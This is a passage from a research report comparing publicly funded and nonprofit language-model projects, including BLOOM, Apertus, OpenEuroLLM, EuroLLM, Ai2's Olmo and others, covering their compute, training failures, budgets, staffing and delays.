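Programming tests suggest that something else was wrong. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, had trained its models on a dataset that was 13 percent code, close to the 11 percent in ROOTS. Its six-billion-parameter GPT-J solved 11.6 percent of a standard set of problems at the first attempt, while the seven-billion-parameter version of BLOOM solved 7.7 percent. That version was trained on 48 tokens per parameter, so a shortage of text does not explain its lower score. The full-size BLOOM solved 15.5 percent, about the same as an EleutherAI model a ninth of its size, though it scored higher than that model when both had a hundred attempts at each problem.

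One possible cause is the extra layer added to stabilize training. BigScience had found in its own experiments that this layer made models worse at tasks given without examples. The switch to BF16 may have made it unnecessary, but the team kept it as a precaution. The choice of text may also have mattered. BigScience objected to selecting data for benchmark scores, and filtered for text "written by humans for humans" regardless of its content. No published experiment separates the effect of the layer from that of the text.

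Part of BLOOM's weakness was easy to fix. BigScience later fine-tuned it on 83 datasets with written instructions. On several tests of reasoning about text, BLOOM had scored near chance, and the new model, BLOOMZ, scored well above it. Two other causes of the weakness, the choice of languages and the choice of data, followed from the project's public aims. The rest were ordinary engineering decisions that a company could also have made.

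### Data and licence

BigScience took more care over its data than most developers. Participants found 252 sources, many of them in hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Fluent speakers set the filters for each language, and the project asked publishers such as *Le Monde* for permission to use their text. Any three people fluent in a language could add it if they promised to look after its data. But 38 percent of ROOTS came from a general crawl of the web, partly because the volunteers had collected less text than the compute budget required. BigScience also planned an international body to govern the data, but it was not ready in time. The project could publish only 223 of the 498 component datasets, so BLOOM was not quite fully open.

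Anyone can download BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, which forbids 13 kinds of use and also covers models derived from it. The licence would probably be hard to enforce, because users run the model on their own computers, where nobody sees what they do with it. BigScience never became a legal entity, so it is unclear who would take a violator to court. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, and if it does not, the licence may bind only those who agreed to it. Little else prevented misuse, since later fine-tuning taught BLOOM tasks such as translation but not when to refuse. The risk was small because the model was weak, but a licence of this kind would be almost no safeguard for a dangerous model.

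### Volunteers with a deadline

Akiki and colleagues write that setting up a legal entity would have taken too long for the timetable. Informality helped people in industry join without asking their managers, but it put off companies whose lawyers wanted a formal partner. It also meant the project could not pay contributors or buy data licences. The project depended on people's enthusiasm and on how busy they were elsewhere.

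Besley and Ghatak's theory predicts that people who believe in a project will accept less money, and hundreds of BigScience's participants worked without pay. But enthusiasm was not enough to meet deadlines. The groups decided by consensus, and when that was too slow, Hugging Face often assigned its own employees to the problem. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have succeeded without those employees. Two Hugging Face employees, one of them part-time, managed the programme, and Akiki and colleagues urge future projects to pay for such managers from the start.

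The fixed training date also forced groups to work in parallel even when one needed another's results. For instance, they should have settled the rules for governing data before collecting any, but there was no time. In a survey at the end, participants complained about poor communication between groups and the dominance of English, and most wanted more steering, more funding and an earlier start. Almost 70 percent said they would join a follow-up project, but only 24 people answered the survey, and they were probably among the more enthusiastic participants.

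### Why there was no second BLOOM

At BLOOM's release, Hugging Face called it "the seed of a living family of models" and promised that it would not be a one-off. BLOOMZ followed, as did BigCode, which trained smaller models for programming, and BigLAM, which worked with library, archive and museum collections. But BigScience never trained a second general model of similar ambition.

The participants did not explain why in their papers, so the reasons have to be inferred. Money was probably not the main one. At BLOOM's price per operation, matching PaLM would have cost around €20 million in computing, which a government can afford. But it would have occupied the same 384 processors for about two years, and nobody was in a position to ask for that, because BigScience had no staff, budget or legal existence once the grant ran out. With no organisation for anyone to rescue, the project ended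 on schedule, whereas the theory of soft budgets predicts that public projects will outlive their usefulness.

Demand also faded, because academics had wanted a large model whose internals they could study, and from 2023 Meta and other companies let them download better ones. Other public bodies, including the Swiss institutions that built Apertus, later trained general models with more compute than BLOOM, but those projects had the backing of permanent employers.

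### From 384 processors to 400,000

BLOOM supports the prediction about building once, under favourable conditions. OpenAI had already shown that the method worked, most of the software existed, and its developers were willing to help. BLOOM does not show how often such attempts succeed, because it is a single case and projects that collapse early seldom leave such complete records. BigScience also did not have to keep up with anyone or operate a dangerous system.

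The International Center for Future Generations' plan would cost about ten thousand times the value of the French grant and use some 400,000 processors. If these failed as often as BLOOM's did, one would break every five to ten minutes, and a run that used them all and saved its work every three hours would hardly ever reach the next save. Companies have learned to train through constant failures, and a public project could learn to as well, but BigScience got much of this expertise from Microsoft and Nvidia. The two companies gave up little by helping with an academic copy of a two-year-old model. Nvidia would probably help a public frontier project too, because it sells the chips, but Microsoft could well refuse, because the project might compete with its AI services.

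## Apertus, trained on the Swiss national supercomputer

Apertus is a family of fully open language models from Swiss institutions that have permanent staff and their own supercomputer. This made a second version possible, whereas BigScience had no organisation left once its grant ran out. The institutions released Apertus 1.0 in September 2025 and Apertus 1.5 in July 2026.

The larger 1.0 model has 70 billion parameters and took about 16 times as much computation to train as BLOOM. By the rule of thumb, training it on 15 trillion tokens required 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A more detailed count by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, comes to 6.74 × 10²⁴. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), the engineers who kept the machine running,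 describe the failures one by one. A later report on Apertus 1.5 lets readers check which lessons lasted.

### The institutions and the machine

Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, lead the project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. According to EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus*, CSCS invested over 10 million GPU-hours in the language model and related specialised models. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, also provided funding, and Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, contributed as a partner. EPFL gave no total in francs. At the price implied by BLOOM's grant, about €2.80 per GPU-hour, 10 million hours would be worth €28 million. This is a rough estimate, because the Swiss processors are newer and it excludes salaries. Even so, it is a small fraction of the $0.5 billion that Abecassis and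 colleagues estimate for a leading training run in 2025.

Apertus was a more public project than BLOOM. University researchers made the decisions, the state paid for most of it, and much of the engineering know-how stayed with CSCS employees. But the machine came from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), and the chips and much of the software came from Nvidia. CSCS's director, Thomas Schulthess, argues in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that it is possible to be digitally sovereign without being autonomous.

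The supercomputer, called Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 processors, each of which combines a GPU with a conventional processor (CPU). Each server, or node, holds four of them, and HPE's Slingshot network connects the nodes. Alps also runs weather forecasts, climate models and other scientific simulations. CSCS wrote software that divides the machine into virtual clusters, so staff can move nodes between groups of users by relabeling and reconfiguring the nodes. During the first campaign the AI cluster had about 1,500 nodes. CSCS could lend Apertus more nodes before a deadline, and could delay system updates on those nodes while installing the updates for other users.

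### Eight months in 2025

Preparations began in 2024, and the main campaign took about eight months. Large-scale pretraining ran from March to early August 2025, first for the 70-billion-parameter model and then for the 8-billion-parameter one. The team finished post-training and testing by early September. A storm interrupted the cooling system, which uses lake water, and the team also had to compete for the supercomputer with CSCS's work for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award. Coles and colleagues advise other centres to plan for such interruptions.

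BigScience had mostly followed a published training recipe, but the Swiss researchers made several changes to the usual one. They used a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch) that nobody had tried on such a large language model. They also replaced a standard mathematical function inside the network with one of their own. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, the combined changes matched the results of the usual recipe with 30–40 percent fewer tokens.

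Training was stable, with no severe spikes in the loss. The only invalid value, probably from a hardware fault, did not recur when the team repeated those steps from a saved copy. The researchers had planned to train on 9 trillion tokens but extended the run to 15 trillion partway through, which was possible because the training schedule did not fix the length in advance. They also tried an 8-bit number format that made training about 26 percent faster, but the loss jumped after roughly 300 billion tokens, and they returned to BF16, the format BLOOM had used.

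Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the peak learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, too low for the 70-billion-parameter model. The schedule was too tight for them to test more values at full scale.

### Five failures

Most of the trouble was in the layers beneath the model, which had all worked well enough for other kinds of science.

Early on, runs with identical settings trained at very different speeds. The engineers compared the training logs with measurements from the rest of the machine and found that other users' jobs were slowing down the shared storage. Hard disks are slow at the many small reads that training requires, but they handle the few enormous files written when saving the model well. CSCS therefore moved the 63 terabytes of training text to flash storage and kept the saved copies of the model on disk. Some of the storage problems returned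 during training of the smaller model, because a small model processes text faster and so puts more load on the storage, even with fewer nodes.

The network also slowed down as the number of nodes grew. When the processors pool their corrections after a step, one late message makes them all wait. The engineers tested each type of communication separately to find which ones slowed with scale. Working with the suppliers, they traced the problem to libfabric, a software library that passes messages to the Slingshot network. Libfabric was sending some short control requests in the same traffic class as ordinary data, so the requests were delayed whenever the network was congested. Since version 2.2, libfabric has included a fix that puts them in the right class. HPE appears to have made the fix, since the Apertus 1.5 report credits the company with repairing the protocol during the first campaign.

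Another fault crashed whole nodes during long jobs. It was a race condition in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and occurred only when two operations overlapped in the wrong order. Nvidia's driver, the software that controls the GPUs, could trigger it. A developer with an Nvidia email address had posted a fix in April 2022, but three years later the newest kernel validated for Alps still lacked it. The engineers put a corrected version of the faulty function into the driver, which they could install much faster than a new kernel.

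Large jobs also tended to crash while starting up, and the engineers had trouble reproducing this in tests. They first blamed the training program, but the defect turned out to be in an Nvidia library that compiles small GPU programs as a job begins. The library failed only occasionally, but one failure stopped the entire job. A bug from the post-training stage shows how quickly such odds grow. Two programs on the same node would pick the same network port about 0.6 percent of the time. If that is the chance for each node, the chance of at least one clash on 256 nodes is

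1 − 0.994²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.79

which is close to the 78 percent that Coles and colleagues report. Nvidia fixed the compiler in a later software package, but Apertus still depended on something in the old one. The team built its own package with only the compiler replaced, and moved to Nvidia's new package later.

The fifth problem was that GPUs ran out of memory unpredictably, on different nodes each time. Linux uses spare memory to cache files it has recently read. On a GH200 the CPU and GPU share one memory system, so some of the cached files ended up in the GPU's part. A defect in how the kernel and driver interacted then prevented Linux from clearing them when the model needed the space. CSCS emptied the caches before each job and excluded any node with less than 90 percent of its GPU memory free. The caches could still refill during a long job, and only a later version of Nvidia's driver fixed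 the problem.

CSCS could therefore find faults and work around them, but it needed Nvidia to make lasting repairs to Nvidia's software. The engineering paper has 23 authors, of whom one works for Nvidia and three for HPE. Both companies were supporting CSCS as a paying customer.

CSCS engineers also helped with the model's code. When the researchers' new mathematical function would not compile with some versions of the software, the engineers rewrote it at a lower level and made it about 20 percent faster. They sped up training further by bundling small messages into larger ones and shifting power from the GPUs' memory to their cores. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on 4,096 GPUs at 723 tokens per second per GPU, about 80 percent as efficiently as in small runs.

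### Why 59 days became three months

At that speed, the whole training run needs

15 × 10¹² tokens ÷ 723 tokens per second ≈ 2.07 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds ≈ 5.8 million GPU-hours

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that training took about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting loading times, failures, downtime and the slow early runs. On 4,096 GPUs, 5.8 million GPU-hours take about 59 days, but the run lasted roughly three months.

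Part of the difference was planned, because the team trained on the first 4.4 trillion tokens with half as many GPUs. At the same speed per GPU, those tokens take 34 days and the remaining 10.6 trillion take 41, for an ideal total of about 76 days. Faults and interruptions probably account for most of the rest.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a team with everything already set up could realistically train the model in 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, about 50% more than the calculation from peak speed gives. A public body that budgets from peak speed alone would run out of computing time with a third of the training left.

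Failures came every few hours. The software saved the model every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, so the average crash lost about 12 minutes of work plus the time to restart. BLOOM lost an average of an hour and a half per crash but crashed only once or twice a week. If failures increase in proportion to the number of processors, a system with the 400,000 processors in the International Center for Future Generations' plan would fail every two or three minutes at the Swiss rate, more often than at BLOOM's rate.

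### The second campaign

For Apertus 1.5, the team continued training the existing models. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the small model on another 4 trillion tokens and the large one on another 2 trillion, including images and audio for the first time. Training used 256 nodes for the small model and 512 nodes (2,048 GPUs) for the large one.

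The project was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, but the logged pretraining runs account for only about 2 million. That figure excludes post-training, testing, experiments and some unlogged stages, and Xu and colleagues do not break down the remaining hours. BigScience's final run also used well under half of that project's computing.

The allocation was also no larger than the one for Apertus 1.0 and its related models. Over the same year, the price of a leading training run more than doubled, according to the projection by Abecassis and colleagues. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the CSCS (2026) announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". The team plans regular releases over the coming years. The canton of Ticino already uses the model to translate sensitive government documents. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus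 lived up to the hype?*, counts more than four million downloads but finds that weaknesses on key tasks limit the model's competitiveness.

For about two weeks in the middle of the project, another group needed all of Alps, so Apertus could train only at night and on weekends, on a timetable that changed at short notice. Abecassis and colleagues want their member countries to pool existing public machines. A frontier project on those machines would also have to compete with other scientists for time.

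When running normally, the large model trained at between 428 and 713 tokens per second per GPU in its three main stages. Its effective speed over the whole running time of the jobs was about 30 percent lower because of start-up, saving, loading and stalls before crashes. Those stages took 734 hours and 101 jobs, so training restarted about every seven hours, after either a failure or the end of a time slot. The 90-day estimate for Apertus 1.0 implies a similar loss of a third. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that experience had reduced the overhead.

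### What the team remembered

Experience did help the engineers solve problems faster. At 256 nodes, training slowed about tenfold whenever it resumed from a saved copy. CSCS traced this to a limit in the network software, partly using what it had learned in 2025, then added the fix to the software that all its users share. The table compares how the two campaigns dealt with similar problems.

| Problem | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 |
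|---|---|---|
| Network slows down at large scale | HPE corrected the protocol | The team switched on the corrected protocol and avoided a collapse in speed |
| Unhealthy nodes disrupt large jobs | CSCS developed quick tests of each node | Every job ran the tests before training |
| Compiled programs clash in shared storage | Engineers moved them to each node's memory | The team kept them on each node, separately for each process |
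| Storage delivers text unevenly | CSCS moved the text to flash | The team tried backed-up disks, then returned to flash |
| Mass downloads alarm internet providers | CSCS changed its procedures | Providers blacklisted a shared address |

The last two rows show the limits of this learning. The team put the training text on backed-up disks because CSCS automatically deletes old files from its faster storage, but the backups made training speed uneven, so the team had to move the text back to flash. CSCS later introduced storage that is nearly as fast and keeps files longer.

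The blacklisting was more serious. During the first campaign, researchers had checked huge numbers of websites to see whether the owners allowed AI training, and internet providers received alerts because the traffic resembled an attack. CSCS updated its rules and monitoring, but this did not prevent a worse incident when the team downloaded images for Apertus 1.5. The images came from a very wide range of addresses, a few of which were on security blacklists. The download software kept retrying addresses that had refused it, until providers blacklisted an internet address that Apertus shared with unrelated projects on Alps. The team stopped downloading and worked with CSCS's network and security staff to build a filter that checked every request against several current lists of dangerous sites. In its first production run, the filter rejected fewer than one in 10,000 downloads.

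The researchers' worst mistakes were in managing their data. They had to discard the first run of the 8-billion-parameter model, partly because its training text was missing the best English web pages, mathematics and code. The files were scattered across personal folders with no master list, and the launch program found only some of them. The researchers had also doubled the learning rate based on small experiments, which turned out to be misleading. Later, the automatic clean-up on Alps deleted parts of the prepared text, which the team could regenerate because it had kept the scripts.

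Staff turnover may explain why the engineering lessons lasted better. Of the 13 CSCS contributors to Apertus 1.0, not counting advisers, 11 also appear in the 1.5 report. Only 6 of the 17 members of the original core research team are in the new core team, and two more are listed as contributors. The same three people led both versions. Universities lose many researchers when they graduate or their contracts end, whereas a supercomputing centre can keep its engineers and build their solutions into software that others use. A public frontier project would probably need permanent jobs for the people who prepare data and design training runs, as well as for its engineers.

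The learning rate for the larger model's new training was set in proportion to the original rate, chosen in 2025, which had probably been too low. Xu and colleagues think this limited how well the model could adapt to images and sound. It was also trained on less of the new material than planned, because its nodes were reassigned to the next Apertus pretraining campaign before it had finished. On most image tests it did little better than the model a ninth of its size.

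## Other national and nonprofit language models

BigScience and the Swiss institutions both finished the models they set out to train, so a judgement based on those two alone would probably be too favourable. Other governments and nonprofits have attempted similar projects since 2023. Their results range from a nonprofit's third generation of models to a 20-member consortium's first model, released after 22 months.

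### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 and aims to build fully open models for all the official EU languages. Its 20 partners are universities, companies and supercomputing centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* gives the total budget as €37.4 million, and the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* gives the EU's share as €20.65 million. If the partners shared the total budget equally over three years, each would have about €620,000 a year, perhaps enough for six researchers.

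The consortium started without a guaranteed supply of computing time, although five supercomputing centres were members. In an early presentation, Hajič listed its sources of computing time as some left over from previous projects, applications to EuroHPC during 2025, and strategic allocations "in the future". In May 2025 the consortium and a separate project, EuroLLM, together won 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, which they used to produce synthetic training text in 40 languages (Unbabel, *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power*, 2025). In December 2025, more than a quarter of the way through the three-year project, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a larger grant of over 10 million GPU-hours on four machines.

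After a year, the consortium had datasets, software that ran on several different supercomputers, and small reference models. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) lists models with 2 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, meant as baselines for other researchers. It also lists a second set, trained on 4 trillion tokens to find the best mix of languages. Each model in the second set took only about an eighth of the compute used to train BLOOM. Hajič said the project still faced "significant challenges, especially in securing more compute for creating the final models".

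OpenEuroLLM and its partners gave different dates for the first real model. The official schedule, OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables*, gave 31 July 2026. In its March progress report, the consortium promised an 8-billion-parameter model by the summer. Five days later, one of the partners said in AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) that it expected the first models in the autumn. In July the model was still training on Leonardo, though OpenEuroLLM had put unfinished versions online. The schedule requires only an "initial release" of weights and tokenizers, so the consortium could argue that the unfinished versions met the deadline.

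The finished base model, Prelude 9B, came out on 2 December 2026 (GeekRadar, *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record*, 2026), four months after the scheduled date. OpenEuroLLM's release announcement, *Prelude 9B*, describes the model as having had no post-training or safety training, and promises a post-trained version "in the next few weeks". The consortium was still preparing to publish the text used in the last fifth of the training run.

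By the rule of thumb, training Prelude's 9.1 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens took 5.5 × 10²³ operations, 1.4 times as many as BLOOM and less than a tenth as many as the larger Apertus model. Leonardo's processors are a variant of the A100s that trained BLOOM. At BLOOM's average speed of 10¹⁴ operations a second per processor, Prelude would need about 1.5 million GPU-hours, or two months on the 1,024 processors that the consortium used. The December grant would cover more than six such runs. The size of the grant cannot explain why Prelude was late, but its timing might, because nobody could safely schedule the full run before the grant was awarded.

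Hajič's worry about the final models is easier to understand. OpenEuroLLM has started on a model with 32 billion parameters, which would take about 5.3 million GPU-hours to train on the same 10 trillion tokens at that speed. BigScience's final run used only 37 percent of its project's computing. If the same ratio held for OpenEuroLLM, Prelude and its successor would need more than 18 million GPU-hours in total. Each hour on the newer processors in JUPITER, Germany's largest supercomputer and one of the four machines, would accomplish more, but the project would still have little computing time to spare.

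The consortium closely followed the network design of Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, but trained its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries. In the consortium's test on Wikipedia articles in 38 languages, the tokenizer used 2.12 tokens per word, 8 percent fewer than a version with half the vocabulary. But a larger vocabulary adds parameters, because the network needs one table to read the entries and another to predict them. In Prelude the two tables hold 2.1 billion parameters, nearly a quarter of the model. English, mathematics and code make up 80 percent of the training text, which leaves about 2 trillion tokens for all other languages.

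### EuroLLM-22B

EuroLLM is a good comparison because its largest model took almost exactly as much computation as Prelude. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model with 22.6 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which works out at 5.4 × 10²³ operations. The developers trained it from scratch, starting with random parameters instead of someone else's model. The report lists 13 affiliations, including universities in Lisbon, Edinburgh and Paris and several companies.

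The team trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then one with 9 billion, then one with 22 billion. Slides by Martins, a Lisbon professor who helps lead the project, show all three sizes next to a single grant of 1.68 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. Each model reused most of the one before. The 22-billion model kept the tokenizer and most of the design, but the team improved the data. For the 9-billion model, the team had used its quality scores only to choose text for the last two stages of training. For the 22-billion model, it sorted all the multilingual web text into three grades and kept the best for the end of training. It then improved the 9-billion model with the newer post-training.

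EuroLLM-22B's post-training depended heavily on companies' models. The team collected public instructions, had open models from firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta answer them, and used another model to pick the best answer. It also removed all the reasoning from these answers, so EuroLLM-22B replies without first reasoning step by step. When the report came out, the leading companies had been selling reasoning models for more than a year.

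The next generation of models seems to be taking longer. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty* reports that the project has another 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER for models that handle more than text. In August 2026, EuroLLM still listed the 22-billion-parameter model as its flagship and two smaller new models as coming "soon", with only previews available.

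### Ai2 and the price of keeping up

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit with about 200 staff, was founded in 2014 by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. It has done more than any other nonprofit to show that nonprofits can keep producing models. It released the first of its fully open Olmo models in early 2024, Olmo 2 that autumn, and Olmo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters, in November 2025.

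Ai2 kept up this pace but did not reach the frontier. Nathan Lambert, a senior researcher on Olmo, left in 2026 and explained why in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. He calls the models "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with others of the same size, and thinks their value lies in letting other researchers study how training works. Ai2 had planned to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025 but was late, and used part of the delay to train a bigger model. It was also slow to react to reasoning models, although it had already been doing similar work. Lambert thinks that fully open post-training methods are now about as far behind the companies' as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing.

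In 2025 Ai2 won $152 million over five years to build open models for scientists. The US government's National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and the chip company Nvidia $77 million, so slightly more than half the money is private. The total comes to about $30 million a year, less than 3 percent of the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project a single leading training run will cost in 2026.

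The new computing cluster began operating in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work has taken up to 82 percent of the computing in some of its training efforts. At that ratio, a project would need more than five times the computing budgeted for the final run alone. The institute argues that openness makes up for part of this, since other laboratories can use its results instead of repeating the experiments.

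By then Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, and Sophie Lebrecht, its chief operating officer, had left. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire, a technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money. Ai2 had full funding for the programmes it planned for 2026, but far too little for the work Farhadi wanted to do.

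By August, Farhadi was running Microsoft's Superintelligence team and building frontier models there (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). Other former Ai2 researchers have joined the same team. Lambert went independent, but admits to very nearly taking an industry job and describes colleagues who wanted to be professors but felt they had to "chase money". These departures fit Besley and Ghatak's theory well.

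Ai2 kept working. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned as a research lead, and on 30 November 2026 Ai2 began a week of releases that included training tools and research agents. The clearest sign of damage so far is Lambert's remark that he never got another big post-training project started after Olmo 3.

### The Gulf, Japan, Spain, the Netherlands and India

Abu Dhabi has put more computation into its models than most European projects have. Its government's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B in 2023 on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 processors rented from Amazon. That took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, twelve times as many as GPT-3. The largest model in the institute's Falcon-H1 series, from 2025, has only 34 billion parameters, but it was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which again comes to roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Falcon's computation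 stayed level while the cost of a leading training run more than doubled each year.

The K2 models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, and took the opposite course. The first, released in 2024, had 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. K2-V2, released in December 2025, had 70 billion parameters and about 12 trillion tokens, so training it took about nine times as much computation. While it trained K2-V2, the university released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on one of Alibaba's models, and later replaced it with a version built on K2-V2.

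Japan's National Institute of Informatics runs LLM-jp, an open group with well over a thousand participants. In December 2024, LLM-jp released a 172-billion-parameter model, almost as large as BLOOM and trained on nearly six times as much text. The models it released in 2025 were smaller. Spain's ALIA programme has a much simpler structure. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained a 40-billion-parameter model on MareNostrum 5, which it operates, and published the model in January 2025.

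The Dutch government gave €13.5 million to GPT-NL in late 2023. The three public bodies building the model decided to use only text they had a clear right to use, so they had to negotiate with publishers. Training began in June 2025, about a year and a half after the funding. A frontier project under the same rule would have to start negotiating long before its chips arrived.

BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, started with a model of 2.9 billion parameters in 2025 and followed it with one of 17 billion in February 2026. The Indian government has awarded it ₹988.6 crore, about $110 million, to work towards a trillion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as in its largest model so far.

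### Paying companies to build

South Korea has made companies compete for state support. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, LG, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, and offered them processors, data and help with hiring. It planned to review the teams about every six months and eliminate the weakest. In the first review, in January 2026, it eliminated NC AI and Naver, the country's largest internet company. Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, against the rule that teams must build their models themselves. The ministry then reopened a place, which went to another start-up, Motif Technologies.

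South Korea dropped Naver, a national champion, after five months. According to the theory of soft budgets, governments find it difficult to cancel projects this promptly. It was easier in this case because Naver did not need the subsidy to survive, whereas closing a public laboratory would put its staff out of work and leave its machines idle. The disadvantage of the Korean approach is that the know-how stays with the companies.

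The US Energy Department has also partnered with a company, the start-up Arcee AI, on Genesis-Science-1, a model for the department's Genesis Mission to speed up research with AI. Arcee had already trained large open-weight models.

In an earlier EU competition, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours of computing time, according to LUMI, the supercomputer in Finland that provided some of the time. One of them, the Latvian firm Tilde, trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the company dealt with the shortage of text in small languages by repeating some of it. Tilde also alternated between training periods when every language was equally represented and periods when each was represented in proportion to how much text it had.

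In February 2026 the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) invited bids for a single, much larger project. The Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced that the winner was a group led by Domyn, an Italian AI company, with two institutes of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The group has to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages.

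By November the group had tested a mixture-of-experts design with 952 billion parameters on JUPITER. The model uses only about 33 billion of them for each token. At first each processor handled 90 tokens a second. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, attributes the low speed to the layout of the machine, which was designed for general scientific use. Data travels 36 times faster between a GPU and the CPU beside it than between servers, and a model this large requires constant data transfer between servers.

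The engineers rearranged the optimizer so that it needed far less communication, and moved intermediate results from GPU memory to CPU memory. They also changed the order of some operations, which freed about 14 gigabytes on each GPU. These changes raised the speed to about 1,300 tokens a second per GPU. At that speed, training on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.1 million GPU-hours instead of 31 million.

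The group overstates its results when it says it has shown that public infrastructure can sustain training at frontier scale. It had not yet trained the model. It had measured speed on groups of 384 processors, which would need almost eight months for a run of that scale, and the Swiss engineers found that their network slowed down as they added more processors.

In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released a model for EU business, according to the translation industry publication Slator. The department took the cheapest route, starting from an existing model and training it further on the EU's archive of professionally translated documents. The base model was Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral had published in December 2023. The new model beat the original on EU texts in every language tested, and the Commission already uses it to summarise documents.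 The base model's age hardly matters for that purpose, but with this approach the department must wait for a company to publish a better one.

Small countries often have little choice. EuroHPC JU's *Slovene Sovereign AI* lists a grant of 40,000 node-hours (160,000 GPU-hours) on Leonardo for a Slovene model. At BLOOM's training speed, that would train a model of Prelude's size on about 1 trillion tokens, a tenth of the number used to train Prelude.

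### Late, smaller or missing

The table puts the projects side by side. Training compute comes from the rule of thumb, and a dash stands for a missing figure.

| Model | Sponsor | Budget | Training compute | Parameters | Release | From scratch | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude (OpenEuroLLM) | EU and 20 partners | €37.4m | 5.5 × 10²³ | 9bn | Dec 2026; promised July 2026 | Yes | 32bn model started |
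| EuroLLM-22B | European universities and firms, EU computing | – | 5.4 × 10²³ | 23bn | Preview 2025, report 2026 | Yes | Announced |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | – | About 10²⁴ | 32bn | Nov 2025; planned June–July 2025 | Yes | Olmo Hybrid, 2026 |
| Falcon-180B | Abu Dhabi | – | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180bn | Sept 2023 | Yes | Several, up to 34bn |
| K2-V2 | Abu Dhabi university | – | 5 × 10²⁴ | 70bn | Dec 2025 | Yes | Reasoning version |
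| LLM-jp-3 | Japan | – | 2 × 10²⁴ | 172bn | Dec 2024 | Yes | Smaller models |
| ALIA-40B | Spain | – | 2 × 10²⁴ | 40bn | Jan 2025 | Yes | Post-trained version |
| GPT-NL | Netherlands | €13.5m | – | – | Training began June 2025 | Yes | – |
| BharatGen Param2 | India | $110m award | – | 17bn | Feb 2026 | Yes | Trillion-parameter goal |
| EUROPA | EU, led by Domyn | – | – | At least 400bn | Speed tests in Nov 2026 | Planned | – |
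| EU Institutional LLM | European Commission | – | – | 47bn | July 2026 | No | – |

Most of these projects produced a model, but that doesn't show how often public attempts succeed, because a project usually enters the record when it wins a grant or publishes weights. The competition that funded Tilde chose four of 94 proposals, and few people will ever hear what became of the other 90. Even among the winners, delays are hard to spot because sponsors rarely publish a firm release date in advance. Olmo 3's delay is known only because Lambert mentioned it after leaving.

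Some projects achieve less than they planned without failing. OpenGPT-X, a German consortium with about €14 million of public money, set out in 2022 to build a European answer to GPT-3. In November 2024 it released Teuken-7B, which was one twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3. The model covered all 24 EU languages, and by 2024 it was sensible to train a small model on plenty of text, but Teuken-7B fell well short of rivaling the leading companies' models. Fraunhofer, which led OpenGPT-X, is now in both OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA.

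### Partners, computers and people

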